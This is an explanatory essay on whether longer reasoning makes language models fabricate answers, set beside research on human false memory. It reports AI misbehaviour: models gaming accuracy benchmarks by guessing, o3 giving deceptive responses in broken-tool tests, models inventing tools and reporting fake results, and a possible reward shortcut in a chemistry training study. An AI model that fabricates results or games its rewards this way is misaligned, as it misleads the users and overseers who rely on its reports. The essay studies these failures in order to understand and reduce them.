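Many real questions aren't about arbitrary facts either. GPT-5 roughly doubled its accuracy on SimpleQA between almost no reasoning and low effort, so it must have stored many answers in training that it couldn't produce immediately. The bound allows for this, because reasoning can help a model retrieve a stored fact or combine several. The bound applies most strongly to the questions that remain after moderate reasoning has recovered what the model knows, which fits the small gains in accuracy at higher effort.

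### What changes when the model can search

The bound on accuracy assumes that the model can get the true birthday only from training. With a search tool, the model may also find it on a web page, so the bound rises.

On BrowseComp-Plus with search, more reasoning led GPT-5 mini to answer slightly more questions (61%, up from 58%), while its error rate among answers fell from 29% to 13%. Without search, more reasoning also led it to answer more questions, but its accuracy stayed flat, so on balance the additional answers only added errors. Greater willingness to answer therefore raises fabrication when the model has no new information to justify the extra answers, but is not harmful in itself.

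### Why models guess in the first place

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because developers train and select them using tests that reward guessing. They compare a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong or blank one, so the student should never leave an answer blank. Even guessing a stranger's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than answering "I don't know."

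If two models have the same knowledge, but Model A admits when it is uncertain and Model B always guesses, Model B will score higher on an accuracy benchmark even though it gives many more false answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a research summary for general readers, gives a real example from SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly, slightly more than gpt-5-thinking-mini's 22%. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on only 26% because it abstained on about half of them.

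The *Nature* paper reviewed ten prominent evaluations and found only one, WildBench, that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. It also works out how a penalty for errors changes the best strategy. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and an abstention earns nothing, then a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of:

p − (1 − p)L

This is positive only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). With no penalty, any chance of being right justifies a guess. With a penalty of 1, as in Artificial Analysis's net score, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%.

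When the researchers stated such penalties in the prompt, all four models they tested (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, each model scored below zero and would have done better by declining every question.

These results show that a prompt can change how readily a model answers, but the argument is about training and evaluation. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested that argument more directly by giving models some reward for answering "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. The size of that reward affected the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. A moderate reward reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

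### Why would longer reasoning make a model more willing to answer?

Incentives to guess don't explain the effect of length. When abstaining scores nothing, guessing is the best strategy however long the model reasons. A model that had fully learned this strategy would answer every question even at low effort, so longer reasoning couldn't turn any abstentions into answers. Something else must make the same model decline a question after a short trace and answer it after a long one. Zhao and colleagues leave the cause to future work.

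Longer reasoning may lead a model to attempt more questions by making it more confident in its answers, or by making it willing to answer with less confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) give some support for this view of abstention in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test and measured each model's confidence from the probability it assigned to its chosen option. They then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the other factors they considered, such as the topic and wording of the question, and the models behaved as though they abstained when their confidence fell below a threshold.

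The researchers also changed the confidence of one model, Gemma 3 27B, by altering its internal activity. They recorded that activity on 25 questions where the model was confident and 25 where it wasn't, then added the difference between the two averages to its activity while it answered new questions. Pushing the activity towards high confidence made the model abstain less, and pushing it the other way made it abstain more. Most of the effect came from the change in confidence rather than a change in the threshold for abstaining. But three of the four models could output no more than three tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how a long trace affects confidence or the threshold.

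Some evidence suggests that reasoning raises confidence. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted how confident experts were in statements from the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel. Its predictions were 6% too confident with no reasoning and 21.3% too confident with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. Predicting experts' confidence is different from judging its own answers, and much of the change may come from starting to reason rather than reasoning for longer. Confidence also seems to grow within some reasoning traces, as in the "maybe in 2005" example.

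Other results are better explained by a lower threshold for answering. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested models on questions that have no proper answer, including mathematics problems with missing information. As the reasoning budget of s1.1, a later version of s1, rose from 512 to 4,096 tokens, the model became more accurate on answerable problems. On unanswerable ones, it abstained about as often as before in one set of problems and less often in another. Reasoning models often expressed doubt in their traces but still gave a definite answer, which looks more like a low threshold for answering than real confidence. The researchers suspect that training rewards had favoured definite answers. The effort setting could also lower the threshold if a model has learned to treat "high" as a request for a result.

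Any explanation has to allow for exceptions. Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B abstained more when they reasoned for longer, and o1 gave mixed results on *AbstentionBench*. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about invented terms and entities, found that a larger reasoning budget didn't raise the hallucination rate. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate was lower at medium effort than at low, the opposite of its pattern on SimpleQA. However, many of its longer traces ran past the token limit, which complicates the comparison.

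More attempts and a memory-like process can therefore both explain the increase. If a model invents supporting details and becomes more confident because of them, it will answer a question it would otherwise have declined, and Zhao and colleagues' analysis will count that answer as an extra attempt. The 2005 example is such a case. Repeating Kumaran and colleagues' measurements after short and long traces would help separate the possibilities. If confidence rose with length while the threshold for answering stayed the same, something in the trace would be making unsupported answers seem more likely, as the comparison with human memory predicts. If models began to answer at lower confidence, the effort setting or their training would be a more likely cause.

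## How much depends on training rather than length?

Training changes how much a model knows, how readily it answers and how long it reasons. When a new reasoning model gives more false answers than an older one, any of these changes could be the cause. Experiments that change a model's training while its reasoning stays about the same length are better evidence of training's own effect, and they show that it is large.

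Write F(M, L) for the share of wrong answers that model M gives when its traces have length L. If an old model A reasons briefly and a new model B reasons at length, the difference between them has two parts:

F(B, long) − F(A, short) = [F(B, short) − F(A, short)] + [F(B, long) − F(B, short)]

The first bracket is the difference between the models at the same length, so it reflects training, size and knowledge. The second is the effect of length within one model, which researchers try to measure by varying effort settings. Comparing B with A gives only the total, so even if B fabricates far more than A, length could have no effect or could reduce fabrication.

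### From o3 to GPT-5

The debate over reasoning and hallucination began with a comparison of this kind in April 2025, when OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* gave results for three reasoning models on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The newer o3 gave false answers twice as often as o1, although it was also more accurate. The last two columns below assume that OpenAI's rates are shares of all questions.

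| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not answered | Error among attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

For every 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more correct answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false. The gap in wrong answers was smaller on SimpleQA, where o3 was wrong on 51% of questions and o1 on 44%. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less.

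OpenAI published no trace lengths with these results and said that the cause needed more research. Longer reasoning or a change in training could have made o3 more likely to attempt an answer.

Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported a lower error rate for a newer reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. On prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing available, 4.5% of its factual claims were incorrect, compared with 12.7% for o3. The rate for gpt-5-main, a faster model without extended reasoning, was 9.6%. A language model with web access graded the claims, and human checkers agreed with it on 75% of the claims they checked.

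Browsing doesn't explain all of the improvement. On open-ended prompts from two public benchmarks, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 even with browsing turned off. On SimpleQA, however, it did only slightly better, answering 40% of questions wrong compared with 46% for o3, and the two models' accuracy was nearly the same.

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with the goal of reducing false claims. It also gave gpt-5-thinking impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. In a test with broken browsing tools, OpenAI classed 11% of gpt-5-thinking's responses as deceptive, compared with 61% of o3's. In another test, OpenAI removed the images from questions about images, and the rates were 9% and 87%.

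These figures show that a capable reasoning model can fabricate less than o3 did. They don't isolate the effect of the new rewards, because the two models probably differ in many other ways.

### Comparing training pipelines

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, grouped reasoning models by training method. Some had supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning traces followed by reinforcement learning, while others had only one of these stages. The researchers compared each model with a non-reasoning counterpart on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, whose questions are generally easier. The table shows accuracy for six of the 12 pairs.

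| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| Both stages | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| Fine-tuning only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
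| Fine-tuning only | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |

All four models with both stages were more accurate than their counterparts on both benchmarks. The eight models with only one stage had lower average accuracy across the two benchmarks than their counterparts. All 12 write long reasoning traces, so having a trace can't explain why some improved and others got worse.

Yao and colleagues treat lower accuracy as a sign of more hallucination, but accuracy also falls when a model fails to answer. This can happen through what they call flaw repetition, in which a model keeps restating the same flawed idea in different words. When asked for a line of dialogue from the television series *House of the Dragon*, DeepMath-Zero kept repeating an invented quotation in its reasoning trace and never gave a valid final answer. The 30-point fall in accuracy for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero may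 include many failures like this.

Flaw repetition occurred in 15% to 18% of DeepMath-Zero's unsuccessful responses and about 6% of GLM-4-Z1-32B's. Think-answer mismatch, where the final answer contradicts the reasoning trace, was rarer, at 4% to 5% for DeepMath-Zero and 1% for GLM-4-Z1-32B. In one case, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B correctly identified Freddie Keppard as the founder of a jazz group in its reasoning but gave "Fred Hager" as its final answer. Most of the unsuccessful responses showed neither behaviour.

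The researchers also measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, answers with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. They asked each model every question ten times and measured its confidence as the share of responses that gave the most common answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero and from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B, which had only the fine-tuning stage. The gap shrank from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both stages.

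If models abstain when their confidence is low, poor calibration would make them abstain on the wrong questions. That could link training to fabrication, but the researchers didn't measure abstention.

They also didn't train any of these models themselves, and the models differ in size, data and developer. One of the four successful pairs was the same model, Qwen3-32B, with reasoning turned off and on. The results therefore don't establish that using both stages prevents fabrication.

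The choice of test can reverse the result. DeepSeek-R1 was better than DeepSeek-V3 at recalling single facts, but *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) found it less reliable on questions that call for several paragraphs of facts. On average, web searches supported 45% of R1's factual claims and 55% of V3's.

### Inventing tools

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, trained models themselves, which gave them more control. They studied models' use of tools, which are external functions a model can call, for example to look up the weather. They wrote requests that each required one of 296 tools, then withheld that tool. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response was to admit that the required tool was missing. Some models instead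 invented a tool, such as a function for telling the time, and reported the result it had supposedly returned.

The researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on tool-use tasks. One had to write out its reasoning before calling a tool, and the other called tools directly. The data, reward and other settings were the same.

| Version | Fabrication with no tools | Fabrication with an irrelevant tool | Score on tool-use tasks |
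|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Reinforcement learning raised fabrication by 7 to 9 points without reasoning and by 45 to 55 points with it. The version with reasoning followed ordinary instructions almost as well as before and used real tools better, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the increase. In a separate run, the researchers trained the original model only on school mathematics problems, and it also invented tools more often.

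This experiment changed two things at once, because the second version reasoned during both training and the test. Reasoning during training may have taught it a stronger habit of calling tools. In the abstract of their 2026 conference version, Yin and colleagues call the link between reasoning training and fabrication causal. In the fuller text, they more cautiously describe reasoning as the factor most closely associated with the increase.

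Turning reasoning on in a finished model tests the second possibility alone. For Qwen3-8B, fabrication rose from 4% to 5% with no tools and from 36% to 57% with an irrelevant tool. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 5% to 9% and from 47% to 51%. With 296 requests per test, only the 21-point rise is clearly larger than chance would produce. All four rises are well below the 49-point gap between the two trained versions in the no-tools test. This suggests that much of that gap came from training, although the comparison is between different models.

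Yin and colleagues then tried to reduce the fabrication. Telling the model not to use tools it didn't have lowered the fabrication rate in the no-tools test only from 90% to 88%. Further training on pairs of good and bad responses lowered it to 56%, but the model's score on tool-use tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. The pairs included cases where the right tool was available and the bad response was a refusal, so the researchers had tried to prevent excessive caution.

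They applied one method to one model, which can't establish their conclusion that reducing fabrication unavoidably makes a model less useful. OpenAI's results with broken tools suggest that a developer can greatly reduce this kind of fabrication in a model that remains very capable, though OpenAI didn't say whether doing so made the model worse in any way.

### Changing the reward but not the length

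*Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of training. It studies models that reason about molecules, because software can check many of the claims in their traces. For example, if a trace mentions a carboxylic acid group, a program can look for that group in the molecule's structure.

The researchers counted a claim as fabricated if the chemical group it named did not appear in the question, the model's answer or, where the task had one, the reference answer. In one example, the model reasoned about nitrogen atoms but then gave the correct molecule, which contained no nitrogen.

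Researchers followed one model through four stages of training. At each stage, they collected 16,107 responses to tasks such as producing a molecule from a description or working out which ingredients would make a given molecule.

| Stage | Fabricated share of checkable claims in the trace |
|---|---|
| Original model (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 34.7% |
| After supervised fine-tuning on chemistry | 22.1% |
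| After reinforcement learning that rewarded answers only | 22.6% |
| After reinforcement learning that also checked the trace | 4.3% |

Rewarding answers alone made almost no difference, possibly because two traces that lead to the same answer earn the same reward, even if one is full of invented chemistry. Training then does not directly favour the accurate trace. After this stage, when the model produced exactly the right molecule from a description, the trace contained at least one fabrication 31% of the time.

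In the last stage, the researchers used a reward with four parts:

reward = 0.1 × format + 0.4 × answer score (only if the trace has no fabrication) + 0.4 × (1 − hallucination score / 100) + 0.2 × supported-claims score

The model therefore received no reward for answering correctly if its trace contained a fabricated group. The last term rewarded it for naming groups that were present, which discouraged it from avoiding errors by making no claims.

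The fabricated share fell by about four-fifths, while the traces stayed about as long and the model did its chemistry tasks no worse. Between 84% and 91% of its traces, depending on the type of task, now contained no detected fabrication. Among the other models Li and colleagues tested, those that reasoned for longer generally fabricated more, but this model did not fit that pattern. The apparent effect of length could therefore have come from differences in training.

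The result comes from a single training run on one model, and the same program provided the rewards and the final scores. That program recognises only certain ways of naming a chemical group. A chemist checked 257 of the claims it extracted and found that it had extracted 97% of them correctly, but nobody measured how many claims it missed. The model might have learned to phrase some false claims in ways the program overlooked.

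The model may also have found a shortcut. A claim counts as supported if it matches the model's own answer, so a model can avoid fabrications by choosing a molecule early and then describing it, even if the molecule is wrong. After the final stage, 22% of the model's traces contained the complete answer, up from 14%. Most traces still didn't contain it, so the shortcut probably explains only part of the improvement.

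These fabrications also differ from a wrong date on SimpleQA because a model can often check a claim about a molecule against the question or its own draft, but has nothing to check an unfamiliar date against. If it never learned the date, a reward can at most teach it to abstain.

### Rewarding factual accuracy

Li and Ng (2025) applied similar rewards to general knowledge in *The Hallucination Dilemma*. They compared each sentence of a trace with Wikipedia passages and scored it 1 if the passages supported it, −1 if they contradicted it and 0 otherwise. The total reward was the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer was correct. They also adjusted the learning signal for each sentence, so that training discouraged false sentences even when the final answer was right.

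They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. On TruthfulQA, a test that invites models to repeat common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 38% to 58%. The model's score on 500 mathematics problems also rose, from 36% to 76%. Some of this improvement could have come from reinforcement learning in general, so a more useful comparison is with a version trained on the same data but rewarded only for its answers. The two versions wrote responses of similar length, but the one with the sentence-level reward made more factually accurate statements.

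Li and Ng also argue that rewarding only the final answer causes fabrication. The usual training method generates several responses to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every response is wrong, all score zero, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from the question. A confident wrong answer can therefore survive training. This better explains why training may fail to remove false answers than why it would create them. In the chemistry study, answer-only rewards left the amount of fabrication almost unchanged.

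Chen and colleagues' training method is a stronger test of the idea that length itself is harmful, because the traces grew longer as it worked. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before writing long factual answers, using a reward of this form:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer is better than the original model's, otherwise 0)

Here T is the number of factual claims in the answer, F is the number that web searches support, and λ and μ set the weights of detail and relevance, respectively. Chen and colleagues set λ to zero in their main version. The supported share of claims rose from 45% to 68% on average across six benchmarks. Unsupported claims per answer fell from 22 to 11, while supported claims rose from 24 to 29. The reasoning traces grew quickly early in training and then levelled off.

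The relevance term was necessary. In an early experiment without it, the researchers asked the model who Leon Wildes was. The answer identified him as an immigration lawyer, included a disclaimer that the model had few details, and was then filled with correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding only precision and detail raised the supported share to 75%, but a separate judge model chose the new answers only 37% of the time. A lower fabrication rate can therefore come from evasive answers as well as from better ones.

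Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, started from the observation that reasoning can make a correct answer wrong. Turning on reasoning for Qwen3-8B corrected its answers to 11.7% of TriviaQA questions but replaced correct answers with wrong ones on another 7.5%. For example, the model correctly said that Australia administers Christmas Island when it answered directly, but chose the United Kingdom after reasoning.

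Their method generates eight responses to each training question, six with reasoning and two direct answers without it, and compares all eight. Suppose a correct response scores 1 and a wrong one −1. If both direct answers are correct but only three of the six reasoned responses are, the average score is 0.25. A correct reasoned response is then 0.75 above average, and a wrong one is 1.25 below. If the method compared the six reasoned responses only with each other, both differences would be 1. Including direct answers therefore weakens the reward for reasoning on questions where reasoning does harm, and strengthens it where reasoning helps.

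Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 22.8% to 25.5% for Qwen3-4B and from 27.6% to 29.6% for Qwen3-8B. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. On the three benchmarks where Wang and colleagues measured length, the smaller model's responses became up to 5% shorter and the larger model's up to 1.5% longer, so shorter reasoning can't account for the gains.

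These gains in accuracy don't show that fabrication fell. The researchers counted abstentions as failures, and their reward penalised them as heavily as wrong answers, so the models may have learned to guess more often. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) reports that another method, TruthRL, avoids this problem by treating correct answers, false answers and expressions of uncertainty as separate outcomes, and that it greatly reduced false answers.

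### How much is left for length?

A model's parameters are the same at low and high effort, so training alone can't explain why its results differ between those settings. But training may determine how a model responds to a higher setting. With longer reasoning, gpt-oss-20b gave more wrong answers and Grok-3 mini gave fewer. Length alone can't explain these opposite results, but a difference in how the two models learned to handle uncertainty could.

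The training experiments also show that long traces don't have to contain many fabrications or lead to them. In the chemistry study, the fabricated share fell from 22.6% to 4.3% without the traces getting shorter, and in Chen and colleagues' experiment the supported share of claims rose as traces grew. These changes are at least as large as most effects of effort within a single model, though the measures are too different for an exact comparison. Most likely, length matters mainly in models whose training left them too prone to making unsupported claims.

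No one has tested this interpretation directly, because none of these researchers ran their retrained models at several reasoning lengths. A direct test would require training two copies of one model, rewarding one only for correct answers and the other for supported claims and appropriate abstention. Both copies would then answer the same closed-book questions at several effort levels. If wrong answers increased with effort only in the first copy, training would explain most of the apparent effect of length. If they increased in both, the cause would more likely be the reasoning trace itself, as in the explanations based on compounding errors, association and mistaken evidence.

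## How does elaboration create false memories in people?

Experiments show that imagining an event, describing it or being made to invent it can each lead someone to remember it falsely later. It is still unclear whether the text of a reasoning trace can similarly push a model towards a false answer. In people, the size of the effect depends on what they elaborate and on what researchers count as a memory. Imagining a childhood event usually only slightly raises people's confidence that it happened. The clearest evidence that more elaboration produces more errors comes from experiments in which people repeatedly imagine simple actions.

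Much of this research grew out of a controversy in the early 1990s, when psychologists feared that some therapists were leading patients to recover memories of childhood abuse that had never happened. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood* (Brewin and Andrews, 2016) reviews the three main methods researchers used to imitate such therapy. In imagination studies, participants picture an event. In false-feedback studies, researchers tell participants that they probably experienced it. In implantation studies, researchers add false testimony from relatives or a doctored photograph.

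### Imagining a childhood event

Garry, Manning, Loftus and Sherman introduced the standard imagination procedure in 1996. *Memory distrust and imagination inflation* (Dudek and Polczyk, 2025) describes its steps. Participants rated how likely it was that each of 40 events had happened to them in childhood, from 1 ("definitely did not happen") to 8 ("definitely did happen"). Two weeks later they imagined four of eight target events that they had rated as unlikely, and the other four served as the control. The experimenters then pretended to have lost the first ratings and asked for new ones.

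Of the participants who imagined breaking a window with their hand, 24% became more confident that it had happened, compared with 12% of those who did not imagine it. Across all the target events that participants had first rated as unlikely, ratings rose for 34% of the imagined events and 25% of the others. Imagining an event therefore raised the share by 9 percentage points, but most ratings did not rise even after imagining.

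Someone whose rating moves from 2 to 3 on the scale has become more confident that the event happened but still thinks it probably didn't. Brewin and Andrews conclude that this is typical of both imagination and false-feedback studies, in which average ratings rise slightly but stay on the unlikely side of the scale.

### The dispute over regression toward the mean

Ratings also rose for a quarter of the events that nobody had imagined. Pezdek and Eddy argued in 2001 that this rise was regression toward the mean, a statistical artefact. A person's rating of a distant childhood event depends partly on chance, such as how they read the question that day. If researchers pick events with low ratings, some of those ratings will be unusually low by chance and will tend to be higher the next time.

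If the average and spread of the ratings are the same on both occasions, and the relationship between them is linear, the expected second rating is:

expected second rating = average + r × (first rating − average)

Suppose the average rating is 4 and the correlation between the two sets of ratings, r, is 0.8. An event first rated 2 then has an expected second rating of 4 + 0.8 × (2 − 4) = 2.4, although nothing has changed anyone's mind. An event first rated 7 has an expected second rating of 6.4.

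Pezdek and Eddy repeated the imagination inflation procedure with younger and older adults and found that low ratings rose and high ratings fell, whether or not the participants had imagined the events. Pezdek and Eddy concluded that imagination inflation was only regression toward the mean.

Garry and colleagues replied in the same year that regression can't explain a difference between imagined and unimagined events. If both groups of events start with similarly low ratings, chance should raise both by the same amount. Subtracting one rise from the other removes the regression and leaves the effect of imagining:

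effect of imagining = rise for imagined events − rise for unimagined events

The reply is right on this point, because regression could explain the 25% of ratings that rose without imagining in the 1996 experiment, but not the further 9 points for imagined events. The objection still applies to any study that reports only the rise for imagined events. The effect is also easy to exaggerate, since most of the increases in the original experiment would probably have happened without imagining.

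A later experiment by Sharman and colleagues, described by Dudek and Polczyk, also counts against a purely statistical explanation. Some participants imagined events through their own eyes. People more often recall old memories as if watching themselves from outside, so this perspective should help them tell the imagined event from a real memory. Other participants rated how plausible the events were before rating again whether the events had happened in their own childhoods, which gave them another reason for the events to feel familiar. Neither cue alone prevented imagination inflation, but participants who received both showed none. Regression to the mean should have raised low ratings in every group. But the plausibility questions might have lowered the second ratings directly, so the result doesn't show exactly how the cues worked.

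Dudek and Polczyk used these cues to study memory distrust, a person's doubt about their own memory. They expected distrust to matter most for people who notice that an imagined event differs from what they remember, because those people must decide which to believe. Such doubt can be dangerous in real interrogations. According to Dudek and Polczyk, one suspect came to distrust his memory, visualised scenes that detectives had suggested and then supplied details of crimes that never took place.

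Their study was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected data. The 279 participants rated a list of childhood events, imagined three of them and rated the list again. The researchers tried to make half of the participants distrust their memories, and gave some of them cues about the source or perspective of the imagined events. People who habitually distrusted their memories showed no more imagination inflation than others. Inducing distrust made no difference either, even among those who received cues.

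Van Bergen and Jelicic had also found no effect in an earlier experiment, in which they told some students that they had done badly at recalling childhood events and asked whether a concussion might explain it. The two experiments make it unlikely that imagination inflation depends on people giving up on their own memories. They don't do much to settle the dispute with Pezdek and Eddy, because they tested who is more susceptible rather than whether the average effect is larger than regression toward the mean would produce.

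Other attempts to identify susceptible people have given mixed results. One study that Dudek and Polczyk cite found more imagination inflation in people who form mental images easily, but several others did not. People who form images easily may also have more practice at recognising their own images, which could offset any tendency for detailed imagery to create false memories.

### Imagining an action several times

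Experiments on simple actions avoid regression problems because the researchers know what each participant did and don't have to select events by their first ratings. They can also directly test whether more elaboration leads to more error.

In two experiments, Goff and Roediger varied how often people imagined an action (*Imagination inflation for action events*, 1998). In the first session, participants heard instructions such as "Break the toothpick". They carried out some of these actions, imagined others and only heard the rest. In a second session, between ten minutes and two weeks later, they imagined actions, some of them new, one, three or five times. In a final test, they had to pick out the actions from the first session and report whether they had performed, imagined or only heard each one.

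The more often participants imagined an action in the second session, the more likely they were to claim that they had performed it in the first. This was true of actions they had only heard about and of actions that hadn't come up in the first session at all. Participants had no real memory of the latter to distort. Later experiments with the same procedure have consistently found that repeated imagining increases false claims.

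But false memories can form without repetition. *Do you remember proposing marriage to the Pepsi machine* (2006) reports an experiment in which participants walked around a campus and performed or imagined actions at different places. Some actions were ordinary and others were bizarre, like the proposal in the title. Other participants watched the experimenter perform the actions or imagined the experimenter doing them. A day later they took a second walk, which included new actions, and two weeks after that they took a memory test. Imagining an action once was enough to produce false memories that it had been performed, even when the action was bizarre or participants had imagined the experimenter doing it.

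Detail matters as well as repetition. In 2003, Thomas, Bulevich and Loftus asked some participants to imagine actions simply and others to include sensory details, such as how an object felt or sounded. Those who included sensory details were later more likely to claim they had performed actions they had only imagined.

These experiments are the closest human counterparts to lengthening a reasoning trace, because the experimenters controlled how much participants elaborated on each action. An important difference is that the participants had to remember their own actions, about which they once had direct evidence, whereas a model that gives a false date may never have had any evidence about that date.

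### Describing what someone else suggested

Police interviewers often ask witnesses for more detail about something the witness has mentioned, or something the interviewer wrongly believes was there. Drivdahl and Zaragoza (2001), in *The role of perceptual elaboration and individual differences*, tested how such questions affect memory after a false suggestion. Some participants answered follow-up questions about the location and appearance of suggested things that were not in the event they had witnessed. They were more likely to falsely remember these things than participants who received only the suggestions.

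Producing the description might have created the false memories in that result, or the extra detail might have done so regardless of its source. To separate these explanations, Lane and Zaragoza (2007) compared participants who generated descriptions of suggested objects with participants who read the same descriptions. Those who generated them had more false memories and more often claimed to recollect vividly that the objects had been in the event.

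Generating a description also improved participants' memory of where the objects had really come from, which suggests that false memories aren't simply a matter of forgetting the source. A person can believe both that they heard about an object in the interview and that they saw it in the original event, and describing the object may strengthen both beliefs. Correctly remembering that they elaborated on the object would then not protect them from believing it was real.

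### Having to invent an answer

In forced-fabrication experiments, witnesses make up the false detail themselves as well as describing it. Zaragoza, Payment and colleagues published an influential version in 2001. Participants watched a film clip and then answered questions about it, including some about things that had never happened. For example, the interviewer asked where a boy had been bleeding after a fall, although the clip showed no bleeding. Participants were told to answer every question and to guess if necessary. The interviewer confirmed some of the invented answers, for example by saying that "knee" was the right answer, and gave neutral feedback on others.

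A week later, participants were more likely to remember an invented detail as part of the film if the interviewer had confirmed it, and they were more confident in those false memories. One to two months after the interview, they were also more likely to mention the confirmed details when describing the film freely. Participants had invented both the confirmed and the unconfirmed details themselves, so the act of inventing them can't explain the difference. The interviewer's confirmation had given them what looked like independent evidence.

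In 2008, Chrobak and Zaragoza made participants invent entire events, with people, places and actions they had never seen. Participants resisted strongly, and they showed few false memories on a recognition test one week later. After eight weeks, however, they included the invented events in their accounts nearly half the time. Some did so after correctly rejecting the same events at one week.

Eight weeks is much longer than the seconds or minutes a model spends on a reasoning trace. The participants knew at first that they were inventing, and most could still tell a week later, so the false memories emerged only after that knowledge had faded or lost its influence. Nothing comparable can happen to a model within one response, because it can still read every earlier token in its context window. If a model comes to rely on its own guess, it does so while the words "maybe in 2005" are still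 available to it.

Whether people remember an invented event as real depends partly on whether it explains something they saw. Suppose a witness sees a man limping and has to invent an earlier event. A fall would explain the limp, while a conversation would not. *Mechanisms of eyewitness suggestibility* describes Chrobak and Zaragoza's 2013 explanatory role hypothesis, that people are more likely to develop false memories of an event when it explains something. Their experiments supported this, since participants who were forced to invent events were especially likely to remember them as real when the events helped to explain outcomes they had witnessed.

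*Mechanisms of eyewitness suggestibility* reports three further experiments, in which the experimenter supplied the false event instead of making participants invent it. Suggestions that explained an outcome participants had witnessed again produced more false memories, so a good explanation seems to be persuasive whether people invent it or get it from someone else.

Researchers still disagree about whether people trust their own inventions more than other people's suggestions. In *Forced confabulation more strongly influences event memory if suggestions are other-generated*, Pezdek, Lam and Sperry (2009) found that an answer supplied by someone else influenced participants' memory more than one they had to invent. This seems to contradict Lane and Zaragoza, who found that generating a description led to more false memories than reading one.

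The two comparisons are different, though. Lane and Zaragoza's participants all got the idea of the object from someone else, so they could assume it had really been there. Some of them then described it. Someone who has to invent the whole answer has a good reason to doubt it, and Pezdek and colleagues' result is what one would expect if people remember that reason. On this reading, self-generated detail is most misleading when it elaborates a claim the person already has some outside reason to accept. No single experiment here varied both the origin of the claim and the origin of the detail, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

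A model that answers a closed-book question invents both the claim and the details, so in this respect it resembles the people who had more reason for doubt. When a question contains a false premise, the user supplies the claim, and the model is more like Lane and Zaragoza's participants.

### Believing and recollecting

People can believe that something happened to them without remembering it. For example, someone may know from family photographs that they visited New York at age two but have no image of the trip. People can also have a vivid image of an event that they have concluded never happened.

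Brewin and Andrews therefore separate three judgements that studies of false memory often combine:

- Autobiographical belief is the belief that the event happened to oneself.
- Recollective experience is the experience of recalling it, usually with visual images.
- Memory confidence is trust that those images are a true record of the event.

Brewin and Andrews reserve the term "full memory" for a recollective experience that the person is confident in. They call a memory partial if researchers have not shown that the person trusts the images.

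Different things influence whether people believe an event happened to them and whether they remember it. In one experiment, researchers told participants that some childhood experiences, such as receiving an enema, had been very common. Participants became more willing to believe that these experiences had happened to them, but did not come to remember them. Other research found that an event's plausibility strongly predicted belief in it but only weakly predicted recollection. Sensory detail, emotion and a sense of reliving the event were associated with recollection but did not predict belief.

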